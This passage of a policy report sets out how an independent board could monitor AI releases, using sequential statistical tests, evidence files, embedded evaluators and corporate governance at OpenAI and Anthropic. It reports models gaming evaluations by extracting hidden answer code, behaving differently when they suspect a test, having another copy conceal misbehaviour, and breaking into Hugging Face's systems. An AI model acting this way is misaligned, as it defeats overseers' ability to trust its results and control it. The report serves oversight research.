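Lowering the risk of missed harm from 10% to 1% barely affects the limit for a halt, but it doubles the number of incident-free conversations needed to widen access, to 2.28 million. Allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm would lower the limit for a halt to four incidents in the first million conversations.

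Under-reporting can make the test miss serious harm. If users report only half of all serious incidents, an agent with three incidents per million will appear to have 1.5, and the original rule will halt it only about one time in five. The chance of missing the harm rises from the 10% recorded in the board's documents to about 80%.

If the board knows that half of all incidents go unreported, it can correct for this by comparing reported rates of 0.5 and 1.5 per million conversations, which makes the score 1.0986n − m. Four reported incidents in the first million conversations would then halt the release, and it could widen only after 2.25 million conversations with none. The board could estimate the unreported share by having people read a random sample of conversations. If it can't estimate the share, it should assume that many incidents go unreported.

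Late reports cause a similar error. If users take a month to notice deleted records, this month's conversations lower the score before any incidents in them are reported and can raise it. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of vaccines in US children, adjusted its expected rates for delays in processing insurance claims. An AI board could instead leave out conversations from the last month.

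Better reporting can mislead a board too. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test in which a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the older one, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The most likely explanation was better data collection over the years. If an AI company added a prominent "report harm" button, its count of reported harms would rise in the same way, and the board would have to adjust for this to avoid punishing the company for adding the button.

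The company may also dispute an incident after the board has counted it. Silva and Maro (2026) show in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* how much a single correction can matter. In their example, four people fall ill in the 12 weeks after a vaccination, all of them in the first four weeks. If the vaccine were harmless, the chance of all four cases falling in those weeks would be 1.2%. If a correction shows that one person fell ill after the fourth week, the relevant chance is that of at least three of the four cases falling in the first four weeks, which is 11.1%, so the evidence of harm is much weaker.

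Their solution is to agree beforehand on the largest number of cases that might later drop out, and to set limits that keep the false alarm rate down even if that many do. In tests like the one for the AI agent, if the board discovers incidents late, it can add them at the next look without creating extra false alarms. A disputed incident should count until the board has settled the dispute, because otherwise the company could delay a halt by disputing everything.

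Incidents may also come in clusters. If one faulty update to a popular program leads the agent to delete records at five firms in an afternoon, the deletions share a single cause, but the Poisson formula treats them as five independent events. The board should decide before launch whether to count faults or victims. Counting victims gives more false alarms but better reflects the harm the board is trying to prevent.

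Finally, the board may not know which unacceptable rate to test. Vaccine monitors often use a version of Wald's test called MaxSPRT, which compares the acceptable rate with whatever higher rate fits the data best. If the board expected μ incidents and has seen a larger number n, the score is

n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ).

Under MaxSPRT, which chooses the incident rate after seeing the data, five incidents where the board expected one give a log-likelihood ratio of 4.05. Choosing the rate this way makes it easier to fit a chance cluster, so the limit for a halt is higher than in a test that fixes the rate in advance. The board needs software to calculate that limit. In a test on the records of about eight million insured Americans, MaxSPRT detected the known side effects of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm about two harmless ones.

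For harms that also happen without AI, such as self-harm among teenagers, μ has to come from past records or a comparison group. If those records are thin, the board should use a version of the test that allows for uncertainty in μ, so that it doesn't treat a rough guess as a fact.

### Choosing the error rates from the costs

The 5% and 10% in the example are conventions, and a board could do better by asking what each mistake would cost. Let a needless halt cost 1 unit and missed harm cost 9. If p is the probability that the agent has the unacceptable rate, the expected cost of letting the release continue is 9p. The expected cost of halting it is 1 − p. Halting is cheaper when

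9p > 1 − p, or p > 10%.

More generally, if missing a harm is k times as bad as halting needlessly, the board should halt once the probability of harm, p, exceeds 1/(1 + k). If missing a harm is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

To calculate p, the board needs a pre-launch estimate. Suppose the reviewers gave the agent a 5% chance of having the unacceptable rate, which is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, 3ⁿe^(−2m). Two incidents in the first million conversations would raise the probability to 6%, and three would raise it to 16%. The board would therefore halt the release at three incidents, rather than the five required by the conventional rule.

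A single incident in the first 176,000 conversations would also be enough. If the board waits to widen access until the probability falls below 1%, the whole rule has a false alarm rate of about 30% and a missed harm rate of about 13%. The false alarm rate follows from the costs and the reviewers' initial doubts, though many scientists would find it shocking. With the same costs, the conventional limit of 2.89 would make sense only if the reviewers had started out about 99.4% sure that the agent was acceptable.

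The calculation compares only halting now with continuing indefinitely, but a board can also keep the release small and wait for more data. Waiting is more useful when incidents are mild and information arrives quickly. It is harder to agree on how to weigh the harm of a needless halt against the harm of failing to halt when necessary. A company will think of lost sales, and users who depend on the agent will lose something too, while the people it harms may have no one to speak for them. The board should set the ratio between these harms before launch and publish it, so that anyone who thinks deleted records do more or less harm than nine needless halts can object.

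### When the users or the model change

Wald's test assumes a constant incident rate, but the rate can change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent causes 30 incidents per million conversations with inexperienced users and 0.7 per million with everyone else. If inexperienced users account for 1% of conversations in the first stage, the overall rate is about one per million, which is acceptable. If they account for 10% after general release, the overall rate rises to about 3.6 per million.

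The board should therefore keep a separate score for each group it has reason to worry about, and start a new count at each stage. Separate scores for groups produce more false alarms, as separate scores for harms do, so the board should choose only a few groups and do so before launch.

Model updates are a bigger threat because they can change the rate suddenly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of a study. A company can do this for a short stage but not for years. Kellogg and colleagues point out that hospitals and other customers may not know that an update has happened. The company should therefore have to report every update to the board.

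A good record can also delay the detection of a later problem. Suppose the agent has had ten million conversations at the acceptable incident rate, and the board has let the score fall to about −9. If an update then tripled the incident rate, the score would take about nine million more conversations, with almost 30 serious incidents, to rise from there to 2.89.

Engineers who monitor factories avoid this with a cumulative sum chart, which resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero. With this chart, the board would notice the faulty update after about two million conversations. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the board should set the limit according to how often it can tolerate one. If an update is large enough to restart the count, the board should carry over any score above zero. Otherwise a company close to a halt could avoid the halt by releasing an update.

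### Tests that allow a look at any time

Newer methods let a board check the results whenever it likes, for any reason, without raising the chance of a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistics, explains them in terms of betting. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent is acceptable, in a game that would be fair if the claim were true. If the bettor becomes rich, the claim is probably false. An e-value is the amount of money the bettor has at any moment.

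The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states for deployed machine learning systems. If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. A board that halts a release when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it looks and whatever prompted it to look.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-value. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 if the agent has the acceptable incident rate. After five incidents in the first million conversations, it is 32.9, well above 20.

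E-values also help a board that can't decide which unacceptable rate to test. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if they depend on each other. The board could split the $1 equally between bets on two, three and ten incidents per million. After the same five incidents, the bets would have e-values of 11.8, 32.9 and 12.3, which average 19.0. The board would have to wait for a sixth incident because it didn't know which rate to expect.

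*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, 2026) compared e-values with traditional limits in simulated trials. Traditional limits were better at detecting a real effect when the data were checked only a few times, on a planned schedule, and e-values did better when monitoring was continuous. An AI board could use O'Brien-Fleming limits at its scheduled meetings to decide on wider access, and e-values to monitor the daily incident count.

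Every guarantee here also depends on assumptions about the data that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through alarms based on e-values. The alarms went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. In the system studied, the automatic response to alarms caused the damage, and the paper found no existing method that limits the damage from responding to a false alarm. It recommends running any such monitor on data with no known problem and reporting how often it goes off. An AI company could do this with records from an older model that everyone considers acceptable.

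Another option is to raise an alarm only when a system's performance gets worse, and to ignore harmless changes in the data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that do this. They could spare a board many pointless investigations, but according to the paper, nobody has yet applied them to evidence for governance decisions.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 chances to do something terrible and it never does. If its true failure rate is p per test, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, because

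p ≈ −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000.

The tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that had ten million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to real use that resembled the tests.

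Under Wald's test, a single case of a very rare harm can be enough to halt a release. Suppose the board would accept one incident in ten billion conversations but not one in 100 million. One incident multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100, which adds 4.6 to the score. If it happens within roughly the first 170 million conversations, the board halts the release at once. The company could widen access only after about 227 million conversations without an incident.

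This works only if the world can tolerate a first case, which rules out harms such as an engineered epidemic. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a needless halt, the board would halt under the cost rule at a probability of one in a million, and no practical number of clean tests could bring its estimate that low. The board would need other reasons to believe that the model can't cause the harm, and triggers based on what the model can do rather than how often it has done it.

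## Getting evidence to the people who decide

A monitoring board can apply its limits only to the incidents it hears about. In a clinical trial, hospitals send their results to a data centre, where a statistician compares the treated and untreated groups and sends the comparison straight to the board, so the sponsor's managers can't soften it or hold it back. The FDA prefers this statistician to come from outside the sponsor. This arrangement can still fail, as it did in the heart drug trial, when slow reports from clinics made 10 deaths look like 3.

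A board overseeing an AI release would need five things from the company, which holds nearly all the evidence:

- test results, including those from tests that went badly or that staff abandoned;
- incident logs, from the company's internal use as well as from customers;
- objections from staff who have worked on the model;
- access to the model, so that outsiders can run their own tests;
- enough time to use that access before the decision.

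The closest equivalent to the independent statistician is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

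OpenAI followed in November with four pilot projects, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower subject.

| Evaluator | Size and length, where published | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand |
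| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | The same, with an extra rule about what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | The same, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
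| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | What happens inside models during training | The same, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff's access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. They can see a few models, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

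In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. A narrow subject lets a small team examine one thing properly, but an evaluator who notices something alarming outside the agreed subject needs OpenAI's permission to look into it.

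None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Amodei has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, which would answer part of this objection.

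Like the statistician in a clinical trial, an evaluator can't stop anything, but this matters less if someone who can reads the report. At present that reader usually works for the company. OpenAI has gone a little further by agreeing that Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that Transluce can take its complaints there. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

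### What the public doesn't see

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish during 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally block any risk conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review hadn't changed the conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but decides which details are too sensitive to publish.

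METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI is speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learn that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, but they can't check the reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

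Private evidence can change the judgment of whether a company has reached one of its own limits. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

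After reading the private version, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, almost four months after mid-July. A board with a trigger tied to that threshold would have needed the private figures in July.

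In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Cotra says that public evidence lets companies copy each other's safety methods and lets outside scientists, who gain less from speed, help set standards, and that it exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Anthropic replies that some of the information would help criminals or competitors.

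A monitoring board would remove part of this conflict, because its members could read confidential evidence without publishing it, as trial boards do. The public would then have to trust the board, and Cotra's argument about exposing bad evaluators applies to boards too. Because commercial secrets in this industry go out of date quickly, a reasonable compromise would be for redactions to expire after a year unless the company can persuade the board that a particular detail is still dangerous.

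### Why test results are weak evidence

Evaluators often have little time with a model before launch. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

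Three months earlier, METR (2026) had given Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the general trend and a little evidence from Anthropic. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and sharply rising computing costs are putting pressure on testers across the field.

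Extra weeks at the end would help with only some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught the problem by testing the final version. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

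A company can also influence the evidence without lying, by choosing which tests outsiders see. If it runs 20 tests and shares the 15 it considers most reliable, the five it drops will probably include some bad results that staff found easy to explain away. Evaluators can guard against this by getting a list of all planned tests before anyone runs them.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, notes in the EconoTimes article that a weaker model with better software around it may outperform a stronger one. If evaluators test a model alone but the company sells it as an agent with tools, the results may understate what customers can do with it.

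Some models cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it left them out. METR didn't consider any of these figures a sound measurement.

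### When the model suspects a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two problems with testing a model that recognises the test. The model may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer and more cooperative than it is. It may also hide what it can do, which is the sandbagging that OpenAI's safety framework tries to allow for.

Models' awareness of being tested has become much more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models after reinforcement learning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they don't give an exact rate of growth.

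A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. But Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. At least some of the models' good behaviour in tests therefore depends on their suspecting that they are being tested.

A clean test record could be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests. If every test counts, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and the board ignores those, only 40 remain, and the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

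That is deliberately harsh, since the other 960 tests probably show something. It may still be too generous, because the 40 might have been the easiest tests, with little opportunity to misbehave, and because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos showed signs of awareness that left no trace in its written reasoning, so a count based on that reasoning gives only a minimum.

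### What a reviewer can still conclude

A model may notice that it is being tested, which is one more reason to trust a bad result more than a good one. If a model writes a working attack, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. If it fails to write one, the reviewer needs to know how hard the testers tried to get its best work. Similarly, deceiving users in a test is a problem worth investigating, but honest behavior may only mean that the model noticed the test.

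Reviewers can also combine several kinds of weak evidence. METR couldn't measure Sol's time horizon, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. This method is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but it would be poor at catching one that had suddenly jumped ahead, which is when a board would most need an accurate assessment.

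Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

It's reasonable to find many reported incidents reassuring and few alarming, but a board can't then set a limit on the number of incidents. The board should instead ask for a direct test of the monitors. Evaluators could plant a known number of examples of bad behaviour in the company's records and count how many the monitors catch. A month with few reported incidents is fairly good news if the monitors catch 95 of 100 planted examples, but means very little if they catch 40.

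*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Giving his own view, Taylor calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. He expects catching them to get harder as models become more capable and more aware of their situation. A board that relies on today's methods should therefore check that they still work for each new model.

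### Incident reports

Incidents during ordinary use avoid some of the problems with tests, because nobody designed the situation and there are fewer signs that the model is being tested. They can also reveal behaviour that evaluators wouldn't have thought to test for. OpenAI's reports to METR included cases in which a model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

But a log contains only what the monitors detect. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

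Staff also decide which alarms to take seriously. A company should number every alarm in sequence as it goes off and keep a record of those that staff later dismiss as false. Evaluators could then read a random sample of the dismissed alarms, and a missing number would show that someone had removed a record.

A serious incident needs its own investigation. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions outside investigators should answer after a model acts against its users' intentions, and the access they might need. It then investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its methods, though not its code. Cotra believes a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. This suggests that companies can release far more evidence about incidents than they usually release about research.

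### Staff as a source

Employees may know that a test was badly designed or that a manager overruled an objection, even if neither fact is in any log. Evaluators can interview them, but Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets managers keep an employee's undocumented objection out of a public report.

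OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made this more pressing. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

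The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from people who mean well. But whichever side is right, employees who read about the case may well decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the company settle disputes about it.

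The law only partly protects employees who report dangers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

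As passed, the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an employee worried about a companion chatbot's effect on teenagers would probably have to rely on other laws.

A board's charter could fill much of this gap. Any employee should be able to speak to a board member in confidence about a release, and the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for it. Board members would have the same duty as employees to keep the company's technology secret, so the company would have little legitimate reason to object.

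### A minimum evidence file

Before each stage of a release, the board should have a file containing at least the following. The numbers are illustrations.

1. A list of every planned test, dated before testing began, with all the results and an explanation for any test that staff changed or abandoned.
2. A description of the model version, tools and safeguards used in each test, and of any differences from what customers will get.
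3. The share of test transcripts in which the model suspected a test, and separate results for the rest.
4. The complete incident log, including dismissed alarms, and the share of planted examples that the monitors caught.
5. A full report from an outside evaluator who had at least 20 working days with the version due for release. It goes to the board at the same time as the company, with nothing removed.
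6. A record of what the evaluator asked to see and what the company refused.
7. Written objections from staff, in their own words and without names if they prefer, with the company's replies.
8. A statement, signed by a named executive, that the company has left out nothing that could reasonably change the decision.

The board's secretary checks the file ten working days before the vote. The file is incomplete if an item is missing or if the company has summarised evidence that the board needs to see in full. The board doesn't vote on an incomplete file, and the release stays at its present size. If the file is still incomplete after 30 days, the board publishes a list of what is missing. If a model is already in use and its incident log is late, the release can't expand until the log arrives.

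The company may supply a missing item at any time, but it can't substitute one item for another, such as good benchmark scores for a missing incident log. As in the ethics review, urgent security fixes don't have to wait.

The company also needs protection from a slow evaluator, who could block a launch just by failing to finish. If the company has provided everything on time and the report is more than ten working days late, the board should accept whatever the evaluator has, or appoint someone else with a fixed deadline. The board should treat any question the evaluator couldn't answer as open, and decide whether a smaller release would be acceptable without the answer.

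METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 would have failed this check on time alone, because METR had 10 working days instead of the required 20.

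## Who can stop a release inside an AI company

A complete evidence file protects the public only if someone who reads it can stop the model's release. At the leading AI companies, that power belongs to managers, directors, or trustees who choose some of the directors.

Suppose a new model is due to launch on Monday. It has passed every test required by the company's safety framework, and the sales team has promised it to customers. On the Wednesday before, an outside evaluator reports a new jailbreak that got the model to answer several dangerous requests, and the head of safety asks for another month. Whether the launch is delayed depends on the company.

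### How OpenAI decides

At OpenAI, a request to delay a release would go to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The group only advises, and according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman could therefore release a model even if the group recommended a delay.

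The group's role comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls the second document a watered-down version of the first. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the second document, but that document doesn't make the group responsible for judging whether a model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. The group's role therefore seems to rest on a voluntary promise.

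Some important decisions also come long before a launch. In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised on 27 June that stopping the test "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI wasn't releasing anything, so a person with the power to halt only releases could not have stopped the test.

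### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as an advisory body and spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety procedures. That September, OpenAI made it an oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee before major launches, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

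All four members also sat on OpenAI's board, and heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how a committee of directors could be independent.

The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and it now turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares but appoints every director of the business. California's attorney general supervises charities and could have objected to the change. He agreed not to, in return for promises set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Five of them bear on a release:

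- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the business.
- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the business gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
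- When directors of the business decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair can attend every board and committee meeting of the business and receives everything its board regularly receives.

Under these terms the committee could give the head of safety the extra month, even though the model had passed all its tests. This is more power than a clinical monitoring board has. It also addresses a weakness of any rule written in advance, because nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, describes the committee's intended role as "pretty active".

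OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so it's unclear how the approval right works. The committee may have to approve a model before it can launch, or the model may launch unless the committee objects. A tied vote would block the launch under the first rule but not the second.

OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". The term surely covers a model that can break into banks, but it may not cover a companion chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it, since the memorandum addresses risks to teenagers in a separate and much vaguer promise.

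### What the committee has done so far

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, members asked for more information before their final review, and waiting for the answers delayed the model. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

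This is encouraging, but Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked OpenAI for a delay that would seriously hurt its business.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the business. The committee's members are part-time, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they knew about the earlier escapes from test environments before the Hugging Face break-in. Under the memorandum, the business must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides, so if the committee is short of staff, the board may not have asked for enough.

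The people who run the nonprofit may not see this as their job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same case that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

The nonprofit's board can also dismiss the directors of the business, but most of those directors sit on both boards. Both state agreements try to reduce this overlap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two directors, including Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who can attend the commercial board's meetings but can't vote there. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled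 by the potential for profits."

OpenAI's nonprofit has to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require his consent. It does state that the committee will continue to have the power to halt releases. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The attorney general would therefore have a good case if OpenAI abolished the power outright, but a weaker one if the committee kept the power and stopped using it.

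### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but it could not make the decision last. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, with jobs on offer at Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

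An independent review concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about AI safety had not caused his dismissal. Many people had assumed that the directors acted because they thought he was careless about safety, and heise online was still reporting a link to safety the year after the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened.

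The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board halted a release on safety grounds. A month's delay hurts employees much less than losing a chief executive they support, and some of them might have asked for the delay. The directors in 2023 also gave the public only a vague reason. A committee could defend a halt much more easily if it could point to a failed test and to a rule the company had accepted months earlier.

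The episode does show that a board can't enforce a decision if the staff would rather leave than accept it. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire. This matters even for an ordinary delay. If Altman launched a model after the committee had told him not to, the directors' main sanction would be to dismiss him, which the board has already tried once without success.

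### How Anthropic decides

To stop a release at Anthropic, the head of safety would have to persuade the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that under that policy these two make the final decision on whether Anthropic has assessed the risks adequately and whether its plans for developing or releasing models can go ahead.

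According to Anthropic's prospectus, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this process.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, which sits above the managers. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders but doesn't make them answer to the public. In the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually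 three.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of shares with very different voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
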